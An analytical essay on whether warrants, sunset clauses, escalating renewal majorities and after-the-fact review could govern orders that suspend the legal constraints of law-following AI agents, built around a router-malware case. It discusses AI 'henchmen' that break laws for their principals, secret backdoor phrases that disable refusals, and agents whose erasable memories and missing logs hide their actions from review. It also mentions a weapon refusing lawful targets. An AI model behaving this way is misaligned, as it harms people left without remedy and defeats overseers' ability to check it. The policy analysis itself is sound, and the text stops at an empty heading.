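# Warrants, sunset clauses and after-the-fact review as conditions on suspending AI agents' legal constraints

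## What it means to suspend an AI agent's legal constraints

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts through a computer on behalf of a person or body, which lawyers call its principal. It can search records, write and run programs, send messages and operate other machines, often with little supervision. Several legal scholars now propose that developers build law-following AI agents, which serve their principals but refuse to act illegally, even when the principal orders it.

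Governments sometimes set ordinary law aside in an emergency. A government that relied on law-following AI agents, or the company that built them, might also want a way to release the agents from their legal constraints. Four safeguards from emergency and surveillance law could apply to such a power: a judge's permission in advance, an automatic end date, a larger majority for each renewal, and disclosure and review afterwards. Legislators and courts designed these safeguards for human officials. Whether they would work for AI agents depends first on what the constraint is and what lifting it would mean.

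### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It discusses agents that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, but acknowledges that a statute would probably need a less demanding definition. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Cambridge meeting of more than forty scholars, describes an agent that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The rule about means matters because people who delegate wrongdoing often name only the result they want and ignore the method.

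The paper contrasts this design with an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would bring the principal more trouble than benefit. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit for the same reason. A henchman and a law-following agent could therefore behave alike for a long time, differing only when a crime would greatly benefit the principal and was unlikely to be detected.

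The article gives priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). It leaves open the full list of laws that AI agents should follow, but does not propose that they obey every law. The law currently imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a short companion essay (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), compares telling an AI to follow the law today to telling a cow or a rock to do so. It proposes a new legal category, the "legal actor", which has duties without necessarily having rights. Until a legislature creates this category, saying that an agent "would break the law" means that a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking it.

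The article argues for using law rather than a code of ethics written by the developer because of law's legitimacy. Elected legislatures enact the law, its sources are widely agreed, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. If the constraint deserves respect because of this public process, then a minister or a company that lifts it by private decision removes the basis for that respect.

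### Why government agents come first

The paper makes its case most forcefully for agents that exercise state power. Such an agent might issue subpoenas, read tax records, break into protected computers, decide who receives benefits or pass orders to soldiers. Human officials who abuse these powers risk prosecution, damage to their reputations and, in some cases, lawsuits from their victims. In the United States, these checks already have serious gaps. Immunity doctrines block many suits, governments often pay the damages their employees owe, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Even so, an official who receives an unlawful order usually has something to lose by carrying it out.

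An AI agent has no liberty, savings or career to lose. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that AI henchmen "cannot be meaningfully punished", and add that an agent trained for loyalty might treat disloyalty as worse than anything a court could impose. Such an agent's main reason to obey the law would be to keep its principal out of trouble. That reason mostly disappears when the principal is immune or the act is hard to trace.

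O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The pharmacy then withholds the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US civil rights law, the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute applies only to "persons". The prisoner would have no remedy for the same injury in a state with strong sovereign immunity, since the pharmacy staff relied on the forged note in good faith.

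They also argue that a workforce of obedient agents would make it easier for a leader to seize power unlawfully, because the leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom might refuse.

All of this is reasoning, without measurements, about how such agents would behave by default. Workshop participants disagreed about private companies, and some thought that liability rules adapted from employment and corporate law would work well enough. O'Keefe and colleagues report that few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human employees. O'Keefe's institute hosted the meeting, so that agreement is modest evidence. Still, the premise is hard to fault, since deterrence works on someone who expects to suffer the penalty. The humans who give the orders can still expect to suffer it, so the prospect of later punishment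 has some deterrent effect on them wherever they lack immunity.

A government could also decline to use AI agents for coercive work. The article takes no firm position on a ban but gives reasons to doubt it: the public would lose real benefits, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may use such agents anyway. Its preferred alternative is a test before deployment, so that no agent enters a sensitive government role until someone has shown that it follows the law. The companion essay suggests that Congress make funding conditional on that proof.

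The argument implies that suspending a legal constraint removes more restraint from an AI agent than from a human official, an inference not stated in the paper. When a government relaxes a rule for human officials, fear of prosecution still deters them from going further than the relaxation allows. In an AI agent, the built-in refusal provides most of that restraint, and suspension lifts the refusal itself.

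### How much obedience, and who may lift it

The article's closing research agenda asks how rigorously an agent should follow the law, or more specifically, when an agent should be capable of an action that it predicts may be unlawful. The article's answer is "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws. The workshop proceedings also doubt that obedience should be perfect, at least for many laws. It is often hard to predict how a rule will apply to new facts. People resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws. Legal systems also seem to need some disobedience in order to develop.

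Allowing an agent to run a small legal risk when the law is unclear is quite different from an emergency power. That permission is ongoing and applies to cases of legal doubt, whereas an official who wants a constraint suspended typically wants immediate action that the law clearly forbids.

An AI agent's refusal to act can do serious harm. In a session on the law of armed conflict, workshop participants considered an autonomous weapon that wrongly declines to engage a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. That agent has misread the law, and the solution is better legal judgment. The harder case is an agent that reads the law correctly when following it does harm.

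O'Keefe and colleagues do not say who could suspend an agent's constraints in that case, for how long, or how anyone could challenge the decision. They raise the possibility of a panel of judges, but only for disputes about what the law requires of agents. The closest they come to a procedure for suspension is a sample rule against knowingly possessing an AI agent that is not law-following, "except under the following circumstances". They leave the circumstances blank.

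### A refusal, and three ways around it

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service has planted malware on several thousand home and small-office routers and uses them to disguise attacks on hospitals and power companies. A government cyber agency orders one of its AI agents to enter each router, delete the malware and fix the security flaw that let it in. The routers are privately owned, most of the owners have noticed nothing, and reaching all of them for consent would take weeks. The country's computer-access law makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without permission, except for officials who hold a warrant. The agency has no warrant, so the agent refuses. It would also refuse to enter the routers if the agency had told it only to rid the network of malware and left the method open, because unauthorised entry would then be an illegal means to a lawful end.

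The facts favour the agency because its purpose is protective and the intrusion on each owner is small. But thousands of people own the machines, and none of them can object before the agent gains access.

Someone at the agency now proposes to "suspend" the constraint. The word could cover three quite different steps.

One option is to make the entry lawful. The agency could obtain a warrant, or the legislature could amend the statute to permit protective entries of this kind. The agent then checks the new legal position and does the work, with its disposition to follow the law intact. Nothing has been overridden, so "suspension" describes this only loosely. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine both lawful and unlawful hacking by AI agents. Their AI investigators hack into a suspect's devices under a search warrant as part of ordinary government work. The danger they want to guard against is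 AI henchmen who hack into citizens' devices in breach of the Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional bar on unreasonable searches, though the technical steps might be identical. Legal limits also still apply to the agent after the change. If the warrant runs for fourteen days, entry on the fifteenth is a crime again and the agent refuses it.

Another way to suspend a constraint is to exempt the agent from a law that still applies. The entry remains a crime, but an official instructs the agent to disregard that one prohibition for this one task. This does require an override, because a law-following agent would otherwise treat the instruction as an illegal order. The closest equivalents in human law are immunities and pardons, which spare a person the penalty but leave the act illegal. The article relies on this distinction in two places: a president's unlawful order stays unlawful even if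 the president is immune from prosecution for giving it, and an agent working out its legal duties should not count on persuading a president to pardon it.

An exempted agent would still obey every other law, so it would not copy the owners' files or sabotage their equipment. But it can no longer use the statute to tell where its permission stops, so the wording of the exemption must define that limit. Exempting the agent is harder to distinguish from making the act lawful when a statute authorises officials to grant exemptions. One practical test is whether a router owner could still argue in court that the entry broke the law.

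The remaining step is to switch off the agent's law-following disposition. The agency might replace the agent with a version that never had that training, or the developer might have built in a command that disables refusal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention one such command, a "backdoor" that lets a user override the legal constraints by entering a secret phrase, and say that anyone who wants law-following AI must be able to rule it out. An official off-switch could be technically identical, differing only in who holds the phrase and under what rules.

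With the disposition gone, the agency has an AI henchman. It may clean the routers well, but it would have no legal scruple about reading their traffic, keeping a hidden way back in, or accepting a further order to enter the router of a journalist investigating the agency. The operation's end date would not restrain it either, since an end date is itself a legal rule.

For permissions of equal breadth, the danger is least when the act is made lawful, greater when the agent is exempted from one law, and greatest when its disposition to follow the law is switched off. This order can change when the permissions differ in breadth. For example, a legislature could permanently legalise official entry into every device in the country, and a law-following agent would comply. It also matters who interprets the law for an agent, because an executive that could make an act lawful simply by declaring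 it so would never need an exemption.

The ordering also assumes that a developer can free an agent from one law without weakening its compliance with the rest, which is an open technical question. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that current training methods give no strong guarantee that agents will follow the law, even without exemptions. If narrow exemptions prove unreliable, an order that formally exempts an agent from one law could in practice come close to switching off its disposition to follow the law, which would further strengthen the case for seeking a warrant or a new statute.

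### Four conditions and two failures

A suspension order is an official act that releases named AI agents from a named legal constraint for a stated purpose and time. Its scope is the agents, laws, acts, targets and dates it covers. In the router case, a narrow order might suspend only the law against unauthorised entry, and only so that one agency's agents could remove one identified piece of malware from a list of affected routers within fourteen days.

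Four conditions could govern such orders:

- Prior approval means that a judge or another independent body gives permission before the suspension takes effect.
- A sunset clause ends the order on a set date unless someone acts to renew it.
- A supermajority escalator requires a larger share of the legislature's votes for each successive renewal.
- After-the-fact review is the examination of a suspension and its uses, once they have happened, by a court, an inspector, the legislature or a public inquiry, and it depends on disclosure, because nobody can examine an order they have never heard of.

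The conditions on a suspension have to prevent two failures. The first is that the suspension may never end. The agency asks for another fortnight because the malware has come back, then for three months because a second hostile group has appeared, and each request looks reasonable on its own. The risk is highest under self-renewal, where the official or branch that uses the power also decides whether to extend it. AI agents add to the risk because they could supply skilled labour cheaply and at great scale. A human team that had to revisit thousands of routers every week would strain its budget, and its managers would want to know when the job would be finished, but agents could continue indefinitely without anyone having to ask that question.

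The other failure is a suspension that nobody can contest. The router owners may never learn that an agent was inside, in which case they cannot complain, sue or ask what else it did there. With human staff, secrets sometimes get out because a participant objects or strikes a deal with prosecutors. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to be less likely to betray their principals, and note that their memories could be erasable. The companion essay describes a tax authority whose agents pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of a conscious decision, so the victims have no basis for a constitutional challenge. The router owners would be in the same position if an agent entered under a secret order and kept no log.

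## Whether procedure can bind emergency power at all

All four conditions are procedures, and a procedure restrains a government only if officials follow it when they are frightened or in a hurry. Political and legal theorists have long disagreed about whether officials do. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of national traditions of emergency law, sorts the usual advice to governments into two camps. Legalists want every response to a crisis to be lawful, so they typically favor writing emergency powers, and limits on them, into the constitution. Extralegalists think the most serious crises call for action outside the law. Other writers doubt that the choice matters much, because they expect written limits to fail.

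### Rome, Rossiter and the case for procedure

The legalists' oldest model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. In a grave emergency, one of the two consuls (the elected heads of government) named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator had a stated task, such as leading an army, and had to step down within six months. *Dictatorship in Rome* (2013) calls this an exceptional but regular power, because the Romans conferred it by precisely defined procedures. The person who declared the emergency did not gain power from it, and the dictatorship expired without a vote.

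Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, a short history of the concept, reports that the Romans appointed no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. From 133 BC the Senate dealt with domestic opponents by decrees urging the consuls to protect the state, which the consuls treated as permission to act against citizens without legal restraint. The men who already governed now used the emergency power themselves. When Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, a special law gave it to him indefinitely. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

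Rome offers mixed evidence on whether procedure can bind emergency power. Earlier dictators appointed for a set task and term did step down, but those limits could not stop politicians from using a less restricted power instead, or from passing a law that removed the term.

Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), tried to turn the Roman idea into rules for modern democracies. An American political scientist, he had studied crisis government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. His argument starts from the claim that constitutional government suits peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. For a while, then, the government must have more power and the people fewer rights, for the sole purpose of saving the state and its constitutional order. Rossiter set eleven criteria for doing this safely, and most of them bear on the four conditions:

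- The people who will hold the emergency powers should decide neither when those powers begin nor when they end.
- No government should take up such powers without making specific provision for ending them.
- Officials should act within legal requirements, change no more than the crisis demands and do nothing permanent.
- Someone must remain answerable for every action taken.

The remaining criteria require real necessity at the outset, a coalition government during the crisis, an end to the powers when the crisis ends, and as full a return as possible to the earlier order. Rossiter's rule about who decides when the powers end bars their holder from renewing them. The law professor Bruce Ackerman later proposed requiring growing majorities to renew the powers, which Rossiter had not asked for.

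Rossiter's history gives some reason to doubt that procedure can bind emergency power. He concluded that every constitutional government that used emergency powers was permanently changed, always toward a stronger state. William Quirk, who introduced the 2002 reissue of Rossiter's book, adds that most of Rossiter's criteria assume the crisis will end, whereas American officials had described the war on terrorism as indefinite. A cyber agency faces much the same problem, since malware can always come back. A fixed end date would bind it better than a promise to stop when the emergency is over.

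The stated task can also be too vague to limit anyone. Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, argues that dictatorship makes preservation the highest goal of politics, whether of a republic, a class or a revolution. An order to remove one piece of malware from a list of routers rules out far more actions than an order to "protect the nation", which rules out almost nothing.

Levinson and Balkin (2010), in an article also called *Constitutional Dictatorship*, define the term as a system in which one person or institution can make and apply binding decisions "unhindered by timely legal checks". They find elements of it in the modern American presidency. On this definition, a court that can eventually rule on the router operation does not provide a timely check if the agents finish the work before the first hearing.

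### Schmitt's doubt about rules

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazi regime after 1933, argued in 1922 that no set of rules could cover the extreme case. He reasoned that a legal rule works only in the normal conditions it presupposes, and that nobody can list in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what ending it will require. Someone must therefore decide, without a rule to settle the answer, whether the emergency exists and what to do about it. A constitution can name this person but cannot dictate the decision. Schmitt called whoever makes the decision the sovereign. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, quotes Schmitt's line "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos" but rejects its full implications.

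Schmitt thought that time limits, lists of permitted powers and checks between institutions made the question of who is sovereign less pressing but did not remove it.

Schmitt's 1926 article distinguishes two types of dictatorship. In a commissarial dictatorship, the constitution stays in force and provides for the dictator's appointment, and the dictator suspends some legal barriers to restore normal conditions. A sovereign dictatorship begins once the old legal order has gone, and its holders use unrestricted power to create a new one. Schmitt gives the example of a revolutionary party that rules in the name of the people's true will until the people can express it freely. The party itself decides when they can, so it can keep renewing its own power indefinitely.

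A suspension order with a purpose and an end date follows the model of commissarial dictatorship, in which emergency power is used to defend the constitution. But once an official has switched off an agent's disposition to follow the law, the agent would have no reason to stop working if its principal began to replace the constitution instead.

Germany's 1919 constitution shows how a commissarial design can fail. Article 48 allowed the president to take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, and to temporarily suspend seven listed rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, immediately, and revoke the measures if it demanded this. The drafters left the details and limits to a later law, which parliament had still not passed when Schmitt wrote in June 1926. Without that law, he observed, the president had wider powers than a typical state-of-emergency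 law would allow. In 1923 a military commander acting under the article banned the state parliament of Saxony from meeting.

The president could also dissolve the Reichstag, which was supposed to supervise him. Rossiter considered this the drafters' fatal mistake. In 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler persuaded the president to suspend the constitution by emergency decree, as the Parliament of Australia recounts. The procedure had such large gaps that its failure is weak evidence against procedure in general. But it also gives little reason to think better drafting would have been enough, since Quirk attributes the collapse to the failure of the Reichstag and of German democracy itself.

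Schmitt's premise that nobody can foresee every emergency is hard to deny, but his conclusion applies to fewer cases than its fame suggests. He distinguished the true exception, in which authority becomes unlimited, from ordinary police emergencies and decrees. A legislature could easily foresee the router operation and describe it in a statute. His argument applies when an official claims that no statute anticipated this kind of emergency, which is a problem because the same official usually chooses how to describe the emergency.

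### When the exception becomes routine

Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher, took Schmitt's account in a more pessimistic direction in *State of Exception* (2003). He argued that governments, including democracies, had increasingly used emergency decrees since the First World War to deal with economic trouble, unrest and terrorism, until the exception became a normal way of governing. His starkest example is the German decree of February 1933, which the regime never repealed, so the Third Reich was legally a twelve-year state of exception. Agamben also held that a suspension leaves people without the law's protection, while officials' commands still have the force of law. If he is right, better procedure offers little protection, because procedure is one way exceptional powers enter ordinary government.

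Gross gives historical support for Agamben's claim about how long emergency powers last. The American executive grew enormously during the Depression and the Second World War, and Britain's cabinet gained power over Parliament during and after the First World War. In both cases, structures built for a crisis outlasted it. Agamben's broader claim is difficult to test because almost any delegation of power to an executive could count as part of the exception. Emergency powers also don't always become permanent, as the early Roman dictatorships show.

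David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, is more hopeful about law and stricter about what counts as law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he distinguished legal "black holes", where officials act free of any legal control, from "grey holes", where some legal constraints exist but are so thin that the government can do more or less as it pleases. He considered grey holes more dangerous because they make the government's acts look legal. He still thought that law could govern emergencies, and that judges, legislators and officials could work together to build real controls, though they could also drift into accepting ever emptier ones.

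In the router case, a statute that barred every court from hearing any claim about the agency's agents would put the owners in a black hole. They would be in a grey hole if a judge had to approve each operation but saw only a one-page summary from the agency, heard nobody on the owners' behalf, and could refuse only if the form was incomplete. The agency could then truthfully say that a judge had approved every entry, and its law-following agents would treat each approval as valid.

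### Politics as the real restraint

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to restrain a modern American president, and that politics does much more. In a crisis the executive has most of the information and can act at once. Legislators and judges act later, know less and fear blame for getting in the way, so legislators hand over broad powers and judges defer. Posner and Vermeule argued that this does not produce tyranny, because presidents still need public support and voters punish leaders they distrust. Presidents may even accept outside checks voluntarily, to show a suspicious public that they can be trusted with the powers.

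Good historical evidence supports the half of their argument that concerns law. Francis Biddle, Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, later remarked that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President". Quirk quotes this in connection with the wartime internment of 70,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry. When the Supreme Court considered that policy in 1944, Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the chief restraint on those who command physical force must be the political judgment of their contemporaries and the moral judgment of history, a view Gross shares.

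But the internment counts equally against relying on politics. The policy targeted an unpopular minority, and political judgment at the time did not prevent it. Voters restrain a leader only when they know about a harm and care about the people who suffer it. In the router case, most owners know nothing, so the director has no public anger to fear. Anyone who thinks politics is the main restraint on emergency power should therefore want early disclosure more than any other condition. Government employees also exert political restraint when they resign or leak, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect obedient AI agents to weaken that restraint.

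### Breaking the law openly

Gross, an American law professor writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, accepts much of the sceptics' history. He starts from three premises: emergencies call for extraordinary responses, constitutional arguments have not greatly constrained governments facing them, and emergency measures will probably seep into ordinary law afterwards. He concludes that bending the law to fit each emergency does lasting damage. The better course is to keep the rule intact and let an official break it openly when the stakes are high enough. He calls this the extra-legal measures model, and it works in four steps:

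1. An official decides that the public good requires an illegal act, and carries it out knowing that it is illegal.
2. The official discloses what happened and gives reasons.
3. The public decides, directly or through its elected representatives, whether to ratify the act.
4. If the public refuses, the official may have to resign or face impeachment, a lawsuit or criminal charges. If it ratifies, the legislature may grant immunity through an act of indemnity, prosecutors may decline to bring charges, or voters may return the official to office.

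Ratification can excuse the official without making the act legal, and victims may still receive compensation. Gross illustrates the model with a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall and will reveal its location only under torture. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, but he expects the investigators to break it. He wants them to answer for it in public rather than obtain a "torture warrant" beforehand.

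The model relies on officials hesitating because they cannot be sure a violation will be ratified. The more serious the violation, the less sure they should be. Gross separates the practical question of what to do from the moral and legal question of whether it was wrong. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke considered a ruler's illegal act for the public good legitimate in itself, because he assumed the people had tacitly agreed to such acts in advance. Gross instead wants explicit approval of the particular act afterward.

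His best historical example is *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 US Supreme Court case. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged merchant ship sailing from a French port. The Court held that the president's instructions could not make the seizure lawful, and upheld damages against Little even though it did not doubt his motives. Congress later reimbursed him, but nobody could have counted on that. Andrew Jackson, who was fined $1,000 for contempt after he ignored a court order and imprisoned a judge in New Orleans, waited 29 years for Congress to repay him.

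Disclosure is the weakest step. Thomas Jefferson believed that the federal government had no constitutional power to buy Louisiana, and he said that Congress must ratify the purchase. But Gross notes that Jefferson admitted the illegality in a private letter. Gross also acknowledges the objection that nothing in the model stops an official from overriding the duty to disclose. An official who breaks one law for the public good can easily believe that secrecy serves it too.

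The threat of punishment may also do little to deter officials. Gross concedes that when someone wins damages from a federal official for a constitutional violation, the American government almost always pays, so the official's personal risk is small. He also concedes that the model puts no limit on what the public may ratify. He answers that if people no longer care about liberty, no constitution will save it. That may be true, but it does little to protect a minority whose fellow citizens care mainly about their own liberty.

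Dyzenhaus objects that Gross's model creates a legal black hole, because it accepts that officials may act where law does not reach. Gross replies that an official who admits to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule still applies, while a government that keeps changing the rules to suit itself teaches the public that it can make anything legal. An order suspending AI agents' legal constraints is itself a legal rule that makes room for emergencies, the kind of arrangement that Gross distrusts. Dyzenhaus would ask how much real control the order imposes.

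### An AI agent in the official's place

Gross's model depends on an official who fears punishment but, in the rare extreme case, breaks the law anyway. An AI agent that always refuses illegal orders cannot fill that role, because it would let the disaster happen. An agent that always obeys cannot fill it either, because it would break the law whenever its principal asked, without the hesitation that is supposed to keep such acts rare.

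Captain Little could have refused the part of the order that went beyond the statute, and he faced personal liability because he did not. If an AI agent had commanded the ship, a court could still have declared the seizure unlawful, but someone other than the agent would have had to bear the liability.

A human official could sign the order and carry the risk. This is a good reply, because Gross's model doesn't require the person who takes responsibility to do the physical work. The director of the cyber agency could order the agents into the routers, announce what had happened, admit that it was illegal and wait for the public's verdict.

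The reply works only if the law holds the director responsible for what the agents do. In *Little v. Barreme*, the officer who obeyed the order was liable for damages, not the president who gave it. If the law kept to this pattern, nobody would be liable when an AI agent obeyed. The same would be true if the director had immunity, or if the order named only the agency or stayed secret.

Even with those problems solved, the signature would not replace the check provided by staff who might have refused to help. One signature is enough to send agents into a thousand routers or a million, so a single official who is reckless or expects a pardon could start the whole operation. Requiring several officials to sign, each personally liable, would restore some of that check.

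Gross's model would also require a way to override AI agents that refuse illegal orders, because they could not otherwise take part in an illegal emergency operation. No one could lawfully use this override, and the government would have to rely on officials to confess whenever they used it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are right to want developers to rule out such backdoors, because an official who did not plan to confess could use them too.

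The alternative is to build no switch and have human staff do the illegal work themselves. Staff would still bear the personal risk on which Gross relies, but the work would be slower and smaller in scale. Where a small human operation could avert the harm, Gross's argument supports keeping the agents' refusal in place.

### What the theories predict

None of these writers assessed the four conditions together or applied them to AI agents, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

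Rossiter's criteria imply that prior approval should help whenever the approver gains no power from the order. Dyzenhaus would add that the approver must have enough information to be able to refuse. Posner and Vermeule would expect judges to approve nearly everything in a crisis. A high approval rate cannot settle this disagreement, because officials may bring only their strongest cases. Better evidence would be whether judges narrow the requests they grant, and whether officials stop when a judge says no. Schmitt would expect officials to carry on if they believed the state's survival was at stake.

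If Rossiter is right, emergency powers with a sunset clause should lapse more often than powers that last until repealed. Agamben would expect legislators to renew them until renewal became routine, and Gross would expect some to reappear in permanent law. A count of expired statutes would therefore be misleading unless it also tracked whether the same powers continued under other laws.

Supermajority escalators require a larger majority each time an emergency power is renewed. Legislatures often vote almost unanimously at the start of a crisis, so on Posner and Vermeule's account a high threshold would matter only once public opinion had divided, when ordinary politics might have ended the power anyway. The escalator would be useful if it blocked a renewal that a simple majority still supported. Germany's experience suggests that its usefulness also depends on whether the executive can dissolve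 or bypass the legislature.

Posner and Vermeule should expect the publicity from after-the-fact review to influence leaders even when the reviewer can impose no penalty. Gross also counts on political embarrassment, but he gives more weight to personal liability, so he should expect review to deter less where the government pays every judgment. For Dyzenhaus, the result would depend on whether reviewers could obtain the full record and order a remedy for the people affected. If reviewers read only the agency's own summary and declared the operation lawful, the router owners would, on his view, be worse off than with no review.

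## Prior approval by a judge

Prior approval is the only one of the four conditions that can stop a suspension before an agent has acted on it. Surveillance law has used it the longest. In many countries, police and intelligence officers need a judge's permission before they tap a telephone or break into a computer. Title III of a 1968 American crime act sets out the procedure for wiretaps in criminal cases in detail.

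### A wiretap warrant, step by step

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the telephone of a suspected drug trafficker. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a senior Justice Department official must authorise the request before a judge sees it. The remaining steps come from the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*:

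1. An officer swears to a written application describing the facts, the suspected crime, the telephone line and the kind of conversation the officer expects to hear. The officer must explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous, and must disclose known earlier applications involving the same people or places.
2. The judge applies the legal standard, probable cause, which means evidence strong enough to make a belief reasonable without proving it. The evidence must support the belief that the suspect is committing a listed crime and that a tap on this line will pick up conversations about it.
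3. The judge hears only the government's side, but can demand more evidence, narrow the order or refuse it.
4. The order must be particular: it names the suspect (if known), the line, the type of conversation, the crime and the agency.
5. The order lasts for thirty days at most, and ends sooner if the officers get what they were after. To extend it they must apply again and report their results so far, or explain why they have none.
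6. The judge may require progress reports along the way. When the order expires, the officers hand over the recordings, protected against editing, and the judge has them sealed.

Most of this would apply to the router operation. The agency would have to explain why it could not ask internet providers to warn their customers instead. To get a second fortnight, it would have to tell the judge how many routers its agents had cleaned and why the rest were still infected. The agents' activity logs could replace the recordings, provided neither the agency nor the agents could alter them.

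### Why a warrant has to be specific

The requirement that warrants be specific grew out of eighteenth-century disputes over general warrants, which let officers choose whom or what to search. In 1763 Lord Halifax, a British secretary of state, ordered the arrest of everyone who wrote, printed or published a newspaper issue that attacked the government. His warrant named none of them, and his men arrested dozens of people. Another of his warrants named its target, the writer John Entick, but let the searchers take all his papers. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), Lord Camden held that no law gave a minister this power and rejected the argument that state necessity could provide it. American colonists had similar complaints about writs of assistance, which allowed customs officers to search any house for smuggled goods. The Fourth Amendment therefore requires every warrant to describe the place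 to be searched and the people or things to be seized.

A judge cannot assess a case unless someone describes it, and the person searched has trouble showing that an officer went too far if the warrant set no limit. AI agents would make both problems worse. A law-following agent treats a valid warrant as part of the law. If a warrant covered "any device linked to hostile activity", the agent would have to decide what counts as a link, and it would act on that decision in thousands of homes.

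### What a judge has no power to permit

A warrant applies an exception already written into the law, though people often describe it as permission to break the law. The U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024) contains both the ban on wiretapping and the procedure for authorising it. Congress set the conditions under which officers may listen, and the judge decides whether a particular case meets them. An officer who taps a line under a valid order has therefore committed no crime.

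A judge can therefore approve only what the statute allows. Under Title III, a judge could not approve a wiretap for a crime that is not on the list, or a beating. To issue the "torture warrant" that Gross rejects, a judge would have to permit something the law forbids in every case, with no legal standard for deciding when to do so.

Prior approval therefore works best when the legislature has already made the act lawful under stated conditions. If an official wants to exempt an agent from a law that still applies, a judge asked to approve the exemption has no standard to apply and is making policy. A legislature could supply a test, for example by allowing official entry into a private router only to remove identified malware, only when no gentler method would work, and never to read the owner's files. But it would then have created an ordinary warrant, so the agent would need no exemption.

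A judge also cannot do much to make it safe to switch off an agent's disposition to follow the law, because that disposition is what would make the agent obey the limits in the judge's order.

### Secret surveillance and the double lock

Intelligence agencies want information about foreign governments and terrorist groups, often without suspecting anyone of an ordinary crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a secret court to rule on their applications for surveillance. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, described the process in letters to Congress (Walton, 2013). One of the court's eleven judges was on duty each week, and the government normally had to submit a draft at least seven days before it wanted a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff read the draft, telephoned the Justice Department with questions and wrote the judge an analysis of its weaknesses.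 The judge then indicated whether to expect approval, conditions or a hearing, and the government could revise the application, go ahead with it or drop it. The court kept the lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes so that a different judge handling a renewal would know about earlier problems.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 uses a "double lock". A minister, or a senior officer in some police cases, decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Lawful interception of communications*, the commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its aim. The commissioner must apply the principles of judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official's decision was lawful rather than simply remaking it. The strength of this check depends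 on how closely the commissioner examines proportionality. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the Act lets the official ask the chief commissioner to decide instead.

| | Title III | FISA | UK double lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | A judge | A judge of the surveillance court | A minister or senior officer, then a judicial commissioner |
| What they must find | Probable cause that the suspect is committing a listed crime | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Necessity and proportionality |
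| Usual maximum | 30 days | 90 days for a US person | Six months |
| Urgent use | Apply within 48 hours | Apply within seven days | Commissioner decides by the third working day |

One advantage of the double lock over approval by an American judge alone is that the public can blame a named politician for a bad warrant, while a judge can still prevent one.

### Acting first in an emergency

All three systems let officials act before the independent decision in urgent cases, but they treat a later refusal differently. Under Title III, courts must treat the conversations as illegally obtained, so prosecutors cannot use them. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, whatever officers did before an urgent interception warrant lapsed remains lawful. For bulk warrants to interfere with equipment, the Act requires officers to stop work in progress as soon as they reasonably can.

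These rules suit surveillance better than they suit an AI operation. A wiretap produces information, which a court can exclude from a trial or order destroyed. If agents have changed the settings on 5,000 routers, a judge's refusal two days later cannot undo whatever broke in the meantime. Agents could also finish the job within the urgent period, before the judge can stop them. An urgent-use clause for AI agents would need tighter limits on what they may do before the ruling, such as a cap on the number of devices or a ban on irreversible changes.

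Urgent warrants are common enough to matter. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, which supervises British surveillance, shows that 565 of 3,028 warrants for targeted equipment interference, a power that covers hacking, were urgent, or almost one in five. For interception, 264 of 3,058 were urgent, or about one in twelve. Many of these may have been true emergencies. But IPCO also reported that public bodies were marking a growing number of requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how) with a priority grade meant only for urgent operational needs.

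A government can loosen the urgency clause in a crisis. Under Part 5 of the British Act, which covers equipment interference, a commissioner must rule on an urgent warrant by the end of the third working day after its issue. During the coronavirus pandemic, temporary regulations moved that deadline to the ninth working day.

### What the approval figures show

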